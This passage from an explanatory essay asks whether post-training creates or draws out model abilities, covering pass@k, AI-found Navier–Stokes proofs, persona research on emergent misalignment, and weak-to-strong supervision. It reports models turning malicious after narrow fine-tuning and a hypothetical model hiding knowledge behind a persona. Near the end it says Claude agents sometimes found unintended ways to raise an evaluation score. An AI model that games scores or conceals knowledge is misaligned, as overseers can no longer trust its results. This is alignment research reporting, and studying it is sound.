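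A base model's measured ability also depends on the prompt. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a report on one such model, found that scores changed substantially with the quality and length of the worked examples in the prompt. On hard problems, its developers left out the examples, which can limit how long a model reasons, and relied on pass@k with many samples. They found that two other base models, from the Qwen3.5 and Nemotron 3 families, could solve difficult tasks this way even when successes were infrequent. A test with one prompt and a few tries would have missed much of this ability.

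Anyone who claims that training created an ability should therefore state how many tries the starting model was given, with what prompt and how much computing power. One sensible limit is the computing power used for the training itself. If the starting model could have solved a problem by using that much on sampling, with the same checker, training hardly made the problem solvable for the first time. Program length, the measure used in the experiments on the superficial alignment hypothesis, requires a similar choice about how long a program may be before it counts as more than elicitation.

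Users often try a question only once. Someone who can't check the answers gains little from a model that is right once in a thousand attempts and a great deal from one that is right 96% of the time. The improvement from training can also carry over to new problems without an answer key, as in the experiment by Yue and colleagues, where the score on new problems rose from 10.2% to 28.3%.

Reinforcement learning could also cross a barrier by improving parts of a solution separately. Suppose a problem takes ten steps and the model gets each step right 10% of the time. It would solve the whole problem about once in 10 billion tries, too rarely for sampling to find the solution in practice. But it would solve two-step problems 1% of the time, often enough to earn rewards. If training on those raised its accuracy to 90% per step, it would solve the ten-step problem about 35% of the time. In Li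 and Liu's terms, training would have created the ability to solve the long problem by drawing out the ability the model already had to take each step.

The formula for a single problem doesn't cover what a model learns from other problems. How far that learning extends is an empirical question. In the chess experiment, the models came to consider more and better moves, but their lines of play hardly got deeper, and they still struggled to find continuations of more than five moves. This limit applies to that particular training, which used small models and a modest amount of computing power.

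### The Navier–Stokes proofs

Solving a famous open problem can show that a system has surpassed the best people, which solving problems with known answers can't. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and for roughly 90 years mathematicians didn't know whether a smooth three-dimensional flow could break down, with speeds growing without limit in a finite time. The Clay Mathematics Institute made this one of its Millennium Prize Problems in 2000. On September 8, 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* announced a proof that such a breakdown is possible when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid, a case that the official problem statement allows.

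On November 20, Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof for a fluid with no outside force. They relied heavily on AI, as the mathematician Terence Tao (2026) described in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity...*. Programs can check both proofs line by line.

Nobody had written such a proof before, so the training data can't have contained one to imitate. OpenAI's result shows that a system built from language models can do better than the best human writers in its data. The chess models that outplayed weak players could have done so by averaging out mistakes, but a majority vote among mathematicians would not have produced this proof.

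The result is much weaker evidence about the language model alone. The group that found the proof had about 10,000 agents working at the same time, each a running copy of the model with its own task. They could run code, read a stored copy of the internet and send messages to each other. They finished about 88 hours after the first agents started, having sent 2.7 million messages and written about 130 billion tokens. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI put the cost in the "millions of dollars".

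Pass@k is a poor description of such a search because the agents didn't make independent attempts. They could build on each other's partial results, so no single agent had to find every unlikely step of the proof by luck. A system might therefore solve a problem that its model would practically never solve alone, even if the model stayed the same.

People also guided the search. According to OpenAI, its researchers told some groups of agents to look for a proof that the flow always stays smooth and others to look for a breakdown. They had also set easier problems, including a related one about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity. When nearly 100 agents solved that problem in about 50 hours, the researchers moved agents from other Millennium problems to this search and gave them the Euler solution. Later they used another AI tool to collect the most useful ideas from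 each group and share them with the others. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* says the agents worked under the direction of OpenAI's mathematicians.

Some of the ideas may have come from people outside the company. Scientific American reports that OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof followed a method similar to the one Buckmaster and Alpöge were using, and that Buckmaster accused the company of adopting it after hearing of their progress. OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents saw the pair's unpublished work. It can't rule out that anonymised data from their use of its products helped to improve its models, but considers this unlikely. Buckmaster and Alpöge's approach built on several years of work by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa on flows that break down under an outside force. The proof is no less of an achievement, but these links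 make it harder to tell how much of the method the system invented.

Checking also came at the end, when a different model, GPT-6 Astra, spent another 17 hours translating the proof into Lean, a language in which a program can verify every step. The result matters for supervision because the researchers, who hadn't solved the problem themselves, could still choose promising directions and didn't have to trust the system's own opinion of its work. Much of what people want from an assistant can't be checked this way.

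OpenAI's account also doesn't show how much each stage of training contributed to the model's ability. The company had been training the model only since August 28, and it switched the agents to a further-trained version during the search. Pre-training may have supplied most of the mathematics, with reinforcement learning making the model persistent and accurate enough to use it. Reinforcement learning may equally have taught the model ways of working that its base version would almost never have shown.

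Researchers could separate these possibilities by giving copies of the model from before and after reinforcement learning the same tools, prompts and computing power, and testing both on problems that no one has solved. The earlier copies might need some fine-tuning to use the tools, and that fine-tuning should contain no mathematics. If the earlier copies solved nearly as many problems as the later ones, the ability would mostly have come from pre-training and the search. If they failed even with many times the computing power, that would be much better evidence that reinforcement learning created the ability than any pass@k comparison so far.

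## The Assistant persona inside the model

Comparing a model's answers before and after training shows what it can do, but not what changed inside it. Researchers who study chatbots' internal activity have paid particular attention to the Assistant persona. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue that pre-training teaches a language model to simulate many characters, and that post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant.

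The theory is mostly about the Assistant's traits and intentions, and leaves open how skilled the Assistant is. It sounds like the average-persona view because in both, a chatbot's answers are an imitation of somebody.

### Training examples as clues to a character

Marks and colleagues treat each post-training example as evidence about who the Assistant is. In terms of the mixture formula, training on answer y to prompt x changes the weight on each kind of character z according to how likely that character was to give the answer:

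new p(z|x) ∝ p(z|x) · p(y|x, z)

The user's messages then shift the weights further, so the Assistant may differ between conversations. Marks and colleagues credit this idea to others, including Andreas, janus, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, and Shanahan and colleagues, who argued in 2023 for understanding chatbots through role-play. They also accept that post-training can teach the model new things. For example, no character in the pre-training text knows Anthropic's format for calling software tools, so the model has to learn it later. In their terms, the model learns that the Assistant knows the format.

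Much of Marks and colleagues' evidence comes from emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in unrelated situations. Betley and colleagues discovered this in 2025, when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on code with security holes and it began giving malicious answers to questions that had nothing to do with code. The effect disappears if the user in each training example asks for insecure code. The model learns to write the same code in both cases, so the code alone can't explain the difference. Marks and colleagues argue that writing insecure code on request suggests an obedient character, while writing it unasked suggests a malicious one. Similarly, a model fine-tuned to use archaic names for birds began answering other questions as if it were the 19th century, and said there were 38 US states.

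One critic replied online that the theory could have explained the opposite result just as well. The critic argued that most people who write insecure code are poorly trained, not malicious, so the theory would also have seemed to fit if the fine-tuned models had stayed friendly. One of the theory's authors answered that the security holes in this dataset looked deliberate and appeared in every example, and that the theory predicts only more malicious answers than before, not that most answers will be malicious.

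A small calculation shows why it matters that every example was bad. Suppose 1% of programmers are malicious and leave a security hole in 50% of their programs, 20% are careless and leave one in 20% of theirs, and the rest are careful and leave one in 1% of theirs. After one insecure program, there is a 9% chance that the programmer is malicious and a 76% chance that the programmer is careless. After six insecure programs in a row, the chance of malice is 92%. But if only one program in five is insecure, careless programmers fit the evidence best in the long run. Malicious ones fit better only if more than about a third of the programs are insecure.

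Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) found in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* that the share of bad examples does matter. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples, mixing good and bad ones in different proportions. The model misbehaved broadly only when at least 25% of the health examples had subtly wrong answers, or at least 75% of the coding examples had insecure code. Real models also update less completely than the calculation suggests. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) found in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* that three emergently misaligned models gave misaligned answers to only 6% to 13% of open questions.

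### The Assistant's place among other characters

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for the Assistant in the internal activity of three chatbots with 27 to 70 billion parameters. They had each chatbot play 275 roles, such as editor and ghost, and answer 240 questions in each role under five prompts. They averaged the internal activity over a role's answers to get a vector for that role, then found the directions along which the vectors differed most.

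In all three models, the main direction ran from fantastical or theatrical characters, such as bards and ghosts, to professionals, such as reviewers, analysts and consultants. When the chatbot answered as itself, its activity was almost at the professional end of this direction, but nearer the middle of the other main directions. The role "generalist" was very close to the Assistant in all three models, while "fool" and "narcissist" were among the furthest from it in two of them.

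Lu and colleagues then defined the Assistant axis as the average activity for the Assistant minus the average for all the roles. To test whether post-training had created it, they took the axis from two post-trained models and added it to the activity of their base models. The base models completed sentences such as "My job is to" more often in the voice of a therapist or consultant, and less often with a religious purpose. They also gave one of the base models text that its post-trained version had written in its roles, and found that the main directions in the two versions' activity were nearly identical.

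This is good evidence that base models already distinguish helpful professionals from other characters. It also counts against the crude average-persona view that the Assistant resembles a typical internet user. But the questions mostly brought out attitudes, such as how a character feels about people who take credit for others' work. A good consultant and a bad one might answer them similarly, so a position near "consultant" is weak evidence of skill.

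### Traits that prompts and training both change

Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) describes a similar method for single traits. Chen and colleagues applied it to two chatbots with 7 and 8 billion parameters. They prompted a model to show a trait and then to avoid it. The vector for that trait is the model's average activity in the first case minus its average activity in the second. They did this mainly for evil, sycophancy (insincere flattery) and a tendency to make things up. Adding the sycophancy vector to the model's activity made it flatter the user.

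Prompts that encouraged a trait raised the model's activity along that trait's vector before it began to answer. Fine-tuning could also shift its activity along the same vectors. In one case, training on wrong answers to math problems increased all three bad traits. Marks and colleagues see this overlap as a sign that fine-tuning works much like a prompt, by changing which character the model is likely to write.

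Wang and colleagues searched for the cause of emergent misalignment without choosing the traits in advance. They split GPT-4o's activity into 2.1 million features with a sparse autoencoder, the kind of tool Jiao and colleagues used on Maia-2. They compared the features before and after fine-tuning on bad advice, picked 1,000 that had become more active, and steered GPT-4o with each one.

The feature with the most control over misalignment responds to quotes from morally questionable characters in ordinary text. Wang and colleagues call it the "toxic persona" feature. Adding it to the original GPT-4o produced malicious answers, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned versions made such answers rarer. Several other influential features respond to sarcasm.

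Reinforcement learning had a similar effect when a grader rewarded wrong advice. A reward carries far less information than a written answer, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the training draws on a character the model already represents. About 120 examples of secure code were enough to almost completely remove the broad misbehaviour that 6,000 insecure ones had caused. That seems too few to rebuild a good character from nothing, so it had probably remained available in the model.

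Later work supports this account. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found related features in four open models. They searched a million web documents for text that activated the features and found many stories about villains and domination. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports finding the relevant directions before any harmful fine-tuning and then intervening on them, using random directions as a control.

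### An able author and a less able character

Nearly all of this evidence is about what a character is like and what it wants. Marks and colleagues discuss ability mainly to explain mistakes that people rarely make, such as miscounting the letters in "strawberry". They compare the language model to an author and the Assistant to a character in the author's story. If a character claims that water boils at 50°C, the author may have wanted the character to be wrong, or may not know the real boiling point. On this account, the Assistant has human-like intentions, but the model's abilities limit how well the Assistant can carry them out.

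It follows that choosing a character doesn't commit the model to an average level of skill. As a rough approximation,

skill shown = the lower of the character's skill and the model's skill

Suppose a model can solve 70% of a set of problems. If it plays a pupil who would solve 40%, it can make enough mistakes to match, but if it plays a professor who would solve 95%, it still scores 70%. This would explain why role prompts lower a chatbot's accuracy more easily than they raise it. In this example the Assistant could score anything up to 70%, depending on how capable a character the training examples suggest.

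Novelists can write characters who seem cleverer than the novelists themselves. They can spend a day on a reply that the character gives at once, and a crime writer can choose the murderer before inventing the clues. A chatbot that reasons at length before answering gets something like that extra time, but it can't choose the solution first, because the user sets the problem. It can therefore imitate an expert's manner more easily than it can work out the answer an expert would give.

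The comparison with an author is compatible with hidden expertise but doesn't establish it. Marks and colleagues say that developers commonly think post-training mostly draws out existing abilities, but that nobody knows how far this is true, and they cite evidence on both sides. In one study, models struggled to learn encryption schemes that were rare in their pre-training data, which suggests that post-training adds little. In another, small models seemed to gain new ability when researchers fine-tuned them on hard chess puzzles.

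Sturgeon and colleagues tested whether a model stops distinguishing true statements from false ones when it plays a character with mistaken beliefs. They had Llama 3.3, with 70 billion parameters, play ten historical figures and five general character types from the same periods. A probe on its internal activity measured how far the model treated a statement as true, on a scale where 0 is typical of false statements and 1 of true ones. Some of the statements were false ones that the character would have believed, such as that light travels through an invisible "aether". The researchers also inserted false claims into the model's earlier answers, then challenged the model or asked questions that depended on those claims.

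| Training | Rise in probe score | Stands by the false claim | Reasons from the false claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on the character's answers | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| More intensive character training | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

After ordinary fine-tuning, the model spoke convincingly as the character, but the probe score hardly changed and the model usually backed down when challenged. It therefore seems to have kept the modern facts, much as Maia-2 kept information about the board at low ratings. The probe may partly measure how plausible a statement sounds, though the model also defended statements with higher scores more often.

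The last row shows a deeper change, but it comes from different statements. The probe score rose most for false claims that denied historical atrocities or praised the people responsible. It hardly moved for neutral facts, so even this change of character seems to have left most ordinary knowledge in place.

### Steering and test scores

A more direct test is to change a model's persona from the inside and see whether its scores on ability tests change. Lu and colleagues did this by setting a minimum for the model's activity along the Assistant axis. If x is the activity at a layer, v the axis and τ the minimum, the new activity is

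x' = x + v · max(0, τ − x·v)

The formula leaves the activity alone if it is already Assistant-like enough and otherwise raises it to the minimum. Applying it at several layers cut harmful answers by nearly 60% on prompts that used role-play to trick the model, without lowering performance on tests of instruction-following, general knowledge, school mathematics and emotional intelligence. The researchers picked the best settings using these same tests, so the results may slightly understate any loss. A large gain on these tests was unlikely, since a chatbot's activity is already close to its usual Assistant level when it answers exam questions.

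Chen and colleagues fine-tuned a model on data that gave it bad traits. Subtracting the trait vectors afterwards improved its behaviour but lowered its MMLU score. Adding the vectors during fine-tuning and removing them afterwards worked better. Because the vectors already supplied the traits, the model had less need to learn them from the data, and its MMLU score hardly changed. The drop in the first case is therefore more likely to come from disturbing the model's activity than from switching it to a less able character.

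Some personas make a model less accurate. Wang and colleagues found that adding a feature for sarcasm and satire caused GPT-4o to make factual errors. This makes sense if the model is writing a character, since a sarcastic person says false things on purpose. Adding the toxic persona feature made the model recommend more illegal acts but did not increase its factual errors.

In *Do LLMs Experience an Internal Polylogue?*, Herrmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026) tried to improve models' reasoning, which they measured on MMLU-Pro. They built vectors for eight personas that match stages of solving a problem, such as a planner, an explorer and a verifier. They then identified which personas were associated with correct answers in each paragraph of a model's reasoning, and strengthened or weakened those personas at those points.

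| | Unchanged | Steered |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 63.3% | 64.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 62.3% | 64.5% |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Nano-8B | 44.4% | 48.8% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 53.0% | 38.5% |

Three models improved slightly and the fourth became much worse. The personas may not be responsible for the gains, because random directions predicted correct answers about as well as the persona vectors did. The personas also represent ways of working rather than levels of skill.

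None of these experiments steers a language model from novice to expert, as Karvonen's vector did for chess. Researchers could build such a vector from a base model's activity on experts' and novices' solutions to the same problems, then add it to the model's activity while it answers questions in other subjects. They could use random vectors of the same length as a control. A clear gain over the control would be better evidence of hidden expertise than the Assistant's closeness to consultants.

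### How much the theory explains

Marks and colleagues acknowledge that the internal evidence may be biased towards features learned in pre-training, because researchers may recognise these more easily than features learned later. They call this a streetlight effect. For example, Wang and colleagues' autoencoder was likely to miss any feature that exists only in the post-trained model, because they trained it only on GPT-4o's activity on pre-training text. In one comparison by other researchers, such features made up less than 1% of the total. But even a few features could matter a great deal, and Marks and colleagues say there is no good way yet to measure how much new learning they represent.

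The theory may also be incomplete. At one extreme, all of a chatbot's goals belong to the Assistant, and the model is only a neutral simulator. At the other, the model has goals of its own and plays the Assistant to serve them. Marks and colleagues are unsure where between these extremes the truth is. In one of their tests, a user promises Claude Sonnet 4.5 a harmless task if a coin lands heads and a harmful one if it lands tails. When Claude continued the user's message, it wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time, while its base model showed no such preference across many versions of the test. The Assistant's preferences had affected text that was supposed to be the user's, so the post-trained model is not purely a predictor.

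A mechanism for switching between characters could also hide ability. Marks and colleagues imagine a model that can write as either Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, or Bob, whose knowledge ends in 2020. If developers train the model to deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics, it might learn to answer as Bob whenever the subject comes up. Bob's answers would be honest, but the system would still be concealing its knowledge of the Games.

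Later studies suggest that emergent misalignment may not be simply a switch to a villain persona. In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, Costa and Vicente (2026) asked four chatbots to answer 30 moral questions on a six-point scale while playing 100 different people. After fine-tuning on insecure code, GPT-4o gave the most extreme ratings 73% of the time, up from 19%. The models also became less consistent when they answered the same question again as the same person. Costa and Vicente conclude that the fine-tuning damaged the models' ability to keep characters distinct. Fine-tuning on secure code had some of the same effects, raising GPT-4o's extreme ratings to 48%, so only part of the damage came from the harmful content.

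The fine-tuned models also still rated care and fairness highly, unlike the original models when told to play toxic characters. None of the four models showed a detectable drop on MMLU. The test had only 228 questions, so it could have missed a drop of a few points, but a model's character can evidently change a lot without a large change in its knowledge.

Other results also suggest that there is no single "evil persona". Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, fine-tuned a chatbot on six kinds of bad examples. Some of the resulting models described themselves as misaligned, while others gave harmful answers but identified as well-behaved AI systems. A deceptive villain would also claim to be well-behaved, so this doesn't refute the theory, but it makes the Assistant's self-description unreliable evidence. Domingues,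 Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, compared eight models and 13 datasets and found that models with similar overall rates of misalignment could misbehave in very different ways. They also warn that a loss of ability can look like bad intentions in tests of misalignment.

Heavier reinforcement learning could weaken the theory further. Networks have learned to play chess and Go at a superhuman level without human examples, so goal-directed behaviour can develop without any persona. Marks and colleagues reply that a language model already has characters to build on, and that adapting one is simpler than starting again, much as evolution adapted the same forelimb bones for different animals. They expect more post-training to leave more room for something new. Developers greatly increased post-training in 2025, and they had not noticed the theory becoming less useful,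 though this was only their impression. One commenter expects reinforcement learning to distort the Assistant gradually until it no longer resembles any character in the pre-training text.

A model's abilities could exceed those of every character in its training data well before its personality became unlike any of theirs. Training on problems with checkable answers rewards correct answers regardless of tone, so it could make the Assistant much better at mathematics while leaving it as polite and consultant-like as before.

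## Strong models trained by weak supervisors

Programs can check a mathematical proof, but they can't check most of what people want from an assistant. For those tasks, a supervisor has to supply the examples, labels or ratings, some of which will be wrong. In experiments on weak supervision, researchers train a capable model on such labels, then compare its answers with correct ones they withheld from training. The supervisor is usually a smaller model standing in for a person, so the researchers can choose the size of the gap in ability between the two models.

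### What each view predicts

Suppose a supervisor answers yes-or-no questions correctly 70% of the time, and a model trained on those answers could be right 90% of the time. If training moves the model towards the supervisor's persona, the model will be right about 70% of the time and agree with the supervisor on almost every new question. If the labels only show the model which task people want it to do, it will be right 90% of the time. It will then agree with the supervisor on only 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 66% of questions, provided its mistakes are independent of the supervisor's. Measuring agreement as well as accuracy therefore helps distinguish the two outcomes.

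The mixture formula suggests when to expect each. Suppose the model weighs two characters. One is a copy of the supervisor, errors included, and the other knows the right answers but errs at random 30% of the time. The supervisor labels ten questions and gets three wrong. If the model can predict exactly which questions the supervisor gets wrong, the copy predicts all ten labels with certainty, while the other character would produce them with a probability of 0.7⁷ × 0.3³, or about 0.2%. The ten labels favour the copy by about 450 to 1, and thirty labels with the same error rate would favour it by about 90 million to 1. But if the model can't predict the errors, the copy predicts the labels no better than the other character, so the labels give the model no reason to prefer the copy.

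So a strong student should copy the errors it finds predictable and ignore the rest.

### Writing answers and judging them

People can often recognise a better answer than they could write, so it matters whether a supervisor writes answers for a model or chooses between the model's own. Suppose a supervisor can write correct answers to 40% of problems, and the model gets 50% right per attempt. The model makes two independent attempts at each problem and the supervisor picks one. Both attempts are right 25% of the time, and exactly one is right 50% of the time. If the supervisor picks the right one in 80% of those mixed pairs, the chosen answers are right 25% + 0.8 × 50% = 65% of the time. Training the model on them could improve it, whereas training it on the supervisor's own answers could make it worse.

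The advantage disappears when wrong answers sound better than right ones. If the supervisor picks the right answer in only 30% of the mixed pairs, the chosen answers are right 40% of the time, which is below the model's accuracy on its own. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that training on human ratings can make models more convincing without making them more accurate.

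*Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026) describes a way to train a strong model with a supervisor that can neither write the answer nor judge it. The strong model answers a question, and a weak model criticises the answer. The strong model then learns to give, without seeing the criticism, the answer it would have given after reading it. The critic doesn't need the solution, but its comments have to be useful and not misleading.

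### A small model supervising GPT-4

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, ran the founding experiment at OpenAI. They used base models from the GPT-4 family, the largest of which took about ten million times as much pre-training computation as the smallest. They fine-tuned a small model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and then fine-tuned a larger model, the student, on those labels. For comparison, they fine-tuned another copy of the larger model on correct labels and treated its score as the ceiling for the student's performance on the task.

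They measured success by the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

A student that only matches its supervisor scores 0, and one that reaches the ceiling scores 1, or 100%. For example, in one of the paper's smaller experiments, on classifying photographs, the supervisor was AlexNet, an older image classifier. The students were simple classifiers attached to two newer networks that had learned from images without labels.

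| Student's network | Supervisor | Student | Ceiling | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 56.6% | 60.7% | 63.7% | 58% |
| ViT-B/8 | 56.6% | 64.2% | 74.9% | 42% |

The second student's PGR is 7.6 / 18.3. This student was more accurate than the first but has a lower PGR because it left more of its potential unused. A higher PGR therefore doesn't necessarily mean higher accuracy.

The main experiments used three kinds of task. In 22 language datasets, the models chose between two labels, for example to judge whether an answer to a science question was right. In chess puzzles, they had to write the best move. In reward modelling, they predicted which of two chatbot answers a person had preferred, using data from ChatGPT's training.

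| Task | PGR with ordinary fine-tuning | What helped most |
|---|---|---|
| Language | About 25% with the smallest supervisor and largest student; often above 50% with better supervisors | A confidence loss, which raised the 25% to nearly 80% |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest supervisors; above 40% for some small gaps in size | Passing the labels through models of intermediate size |
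| Reward modelling | About 10%, and rarely above 20% | First training the student to predict the chatbot answers as text, which added 10 to 20 points |

The student outperformed its supervisor in nearly every combination of sizes. This counts against the simplest prediction of the average-persona view, that a model trained on someone's answers performs at that person's level. But the results were worst on reward modelling, the task closest to how companies train chatbots. Burns and colleagues conclude that training on human feedback will probably work poorly for models far more capable than people unless researchers find better methods.

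PGR can also make weak supervision look more useful than it is, because it compares the student with the supervisor and not with the student's own starting point. In chess, some students with very weak supervisors did worse than the same base model without fine-tuning. They outperformed their supervisors only because they had started far ahead. The chess games in the pre-training data were all by players rated 1800 or higher, so these students had already seen better moves than the ones their supervisors taught them.

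The students' knowledge was sometimes easy to draw out. On many of the language tests, prompting the largest models with five correctly labelled examples worked about as well as fine-tuning them.

### Letting the student disagree

The confidence loss rewards the student for trusting its own answer. In ordinary fine-tuning, the target for each question is the supervisor's probability of "yes", s. Burns and colleagues replaced it with

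target = (1 − α) · s + α · a

where a is the student's current answer, rounded to 1 for "yes" or 0 for "no". Suppose the supervisor gives "yes" a probability of 80% and the student leans towards "no". With α at 0.75, the value they used for the largest students, the target is 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0 = 0.2. Training now pushes the student towards "no", against its supervisor. They raised α from zero over the first fifth of training, so the student could learn from the labels what the task was before it began to overrule them.

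The method did slightly worse than ordinary fine-tuning for smaller students. It also relied on the fact that half of the right answers were "yes", which a supervisor might not know in practice. And it strengthens the student's initial predictions, so it should help only where those are better than the supervisor's.

### Which errors the students copied

If a student shared none of its supervisor's errors, the two could agree at most as often as the supervisor was right. With ordinary fine-tuning they often agreed noticeably more than that, so they shared some errors. But two models can fail on the same hard question without one copying the other. The change in accuracy during training is better evidence of copying. When the student was much larger than its supervisor, its accuracy often rose at first, then fell before it had seen every label once. It couldn't have been memorising repeated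 examples, so it was probably learning the supervisor's errors.

Stopping training when each student performed best would have raised PGR by about 15 points on the language tests and 5 in reward modelling. But finding that moment requires the correct answers, which a real supervisor wouldn't have. The confidence loss gave some of the same benefit, mainly by making students copy fewer errors. In a few cases, students trained with it agreed with the correct answers more often than with the labels they had learned from.

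Larger students copied fewer of their supervisors' errors than smaller ones, although one might expect a larger model to be better at predicting anything, including mistakes. Burns and colleagues suggest that pre-trained models have trouble learning smaller models' errors from limited data.

To test whether predictability matters, they trained simple classifiers on science questions with three kinds of faulty labels. When the supervisor's errors were predictable enough for the student to reproduce exactly, the student hardly improved on the supervisor. When the errors were random, the student became much more accurate than its labels, because scattered errors cancel out. When the labels contained both kinds of error, the student avoided the random ones and was about as accurate as a supervisor who made only the predictable ones.

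Another experiment made copying as easy as possible by adding the supervisor's opinion to every question and then asking for the student's. Average PGR fell from about 20% to 0.2%, or from about 80% to about 5% with the confidence loss. The students were as capable as before, so knowing the right answers evidently did not stop them from copying the supervisor's labels once those were easy to predict.

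### Why people may be easier to copy

Burns and colleagues name two main ways in which their experiment differs from people supervising a model more capable than themselves. The first is that a model should find human mistakes much easier to predict than a small model's, because it has read an enormous amount of text by people and very little by small language models. In TruthfulQA, larger models matched popular misconceptions more closely, which supports this worry. The finding that larger students copy their supervisors' errors less may therefore not hold when the supervisors are human.

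The other difference is that pre-training text already contains human-level work on the tasks tested. GPT-4 had almost certainly read correct answers to similar science questions, so the weak labels only had to point it towards what competent people had written. Pre-training text would contain no such examples of better-than-human abilities, so these might be harder to draw out. The experiment with photographs partly addresses this, because the students' networks had never seen labels for any image. But people are good at recognising objects in photographs, so the experiment doesn't test an ability beyond theirs.

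A supporter of the average-persona view can therefore accept the main result. The labels may have led GPT-4 to imitate people who knew the answers, not the small model that supplied the labels. GPT-4 would then be better than its supervisor but no better than the best writers in its data.

### Later tests with weak labels

If a student's advantage comes from pre-training, it should be missing early in pre-training. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on hundreds of intermediate versions of the open models Pythia and OLMo. Early versions did not outperform their supervisors, but later ones did, and the change was fairly abrupt.

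They also analysed a simplified student with parameters w, where v* are the correct parameters and L is the student's loss on the weak labels. If w starts close enough to v*, then

⟨∇L(w), w − v*⟩ ≥ μ‖w − v*‖² − φ‖w − v*‖

The left side is positive when training moves the student towards the correct parameters, v*. φ measures how far the supervisor's errors distort training, and μ measures how strongly correct labels would pull the student towards v*. The right side is positive while the student is farther than φ/μ from v*. The student therefore improves at first, then stalls at a distance that depends on the supervisor's bias. In this analysis, pre-training puts the student close enough to v* for the pull to work. A student that starts from random parameters learns almost nothing about the task, even from correct labels.

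Other theoretical work shows that a student can beat its teacher without any hidden knowledge. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (2026) analyses students that have not been pre-trained and whose only advantage is a larger network. They can still do better than the teacher if training stops before they learn too many of its mistakes. In some of the cases that *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) covers, the student beats the teacher only when the number of weak labels falls within a certain range, so adding more eventually does harm. A student's success therefore doesn't prove that it already had the ability. The results on Pythia and OLMo are better evidence, because they tie success to how much pre-training the student had received.

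Filtering the labels can also help. *Trust Functions* (2026) describes a small network that uses the supervisor's internal activity to predict whether each label is right. Students trained on the labels that passed this filter did as well as students trained on correct labels, and sometimes better, in tests of knowledge, quantitative reasoning and strategy games. Burns and colleagues had tried a cruder filter that kept only the labels their supervisor was most confident about, but it stopped helping once the labels were about 70% to 80% accurate. The newer method applies more directly to model supervisors than to human ones, whose internal activity can't be read in the same way.

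Reinforcement learning can also work with unreliable rewards, but not for every model. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) tested training with as few as eight problems, with noisy rewards, and with the model's own majority answer in place of an answer key. The models that failed memorised answers instead of learning reasoning that worked on other problems.

AI agents have also searched for better ways to train on weak labels. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*, the student was a 4-billion-parameter Qwen base model and the supervisor was a 0.5-billion-parameter chatbot. Two people spent seven days improving four known methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Copies of Claude then worked for five more days, at a cost of about $18,000, and reached 0.97. The copies could score their attempts on an evaluation server, and Anthropic reports that they sometimes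 found unintended ways to raise the score. According to The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*, the improvement did not carry over to production. Anyone who chooses a method by its PGR is relying on correct answers, even if the student never sees them. Burns and colleagues had the same problem on a smaller scale, and tried to limit it by setting aside their largest model and about half of the language tests until the end.

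### Training without a supervisor's labels

If the labels only point to what the model already knows, the model might be able to supply them itself. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, developed a method for this called internal coherence maximization. It starts with unlabelled claims, such as "this solution to the problem is correct", and looks for a set of true-or-false labels that fit together according to the base model. The score for a set of labels is

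U = α · Σ_i log P(y_i | x_i, all the other labelled examples) − number of contradictions

where x_i is a claim, y_i its label, and α a weight. The first term measures mutual predictability, or how well the model can guess each label after reading all the others. Suppose 100 labels follow an idea the model recognises, and it gives each one a probability of 90%. The sum is then about −10.5. If the labels are jumbled and the model can only guess, each has a probability of 50% and the sum is −69.3.

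Labelling every claim "true" would also make the labels easy to predict. To prevent this, the researchers supply simple rules, for example that two different answers to the same arithmetic problem can't both be right. There are far too many possible sets of labels to try them all, so the search goes step by step:

1. Choose a few claims, usually eight, and label them at random.
2. Choose another claim, show the base model the labelled ones in a prompt, and give the new claim whichever label the model finds more probable.
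3. If the new label contradicts an earlier one, try the consistent combinations for that pair and keep the one with the best score.
4. Compare the new score with the old one. Accept the change if the score went up. If it went down, accept it only with a probability that shrinks with the size of the drop and as the search goes on.
5. Repeat, sometimes returning to claims that already have labels, so that early mistakes can be corrected.

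Finally, the researchers fine-tune the base model on the labels or put them in its prompt. Even when all eight starting labels were wrong, accuracy on TruthfulQA fell only moderately, because later steps corrected most of the errors.

### Comparison with human labels

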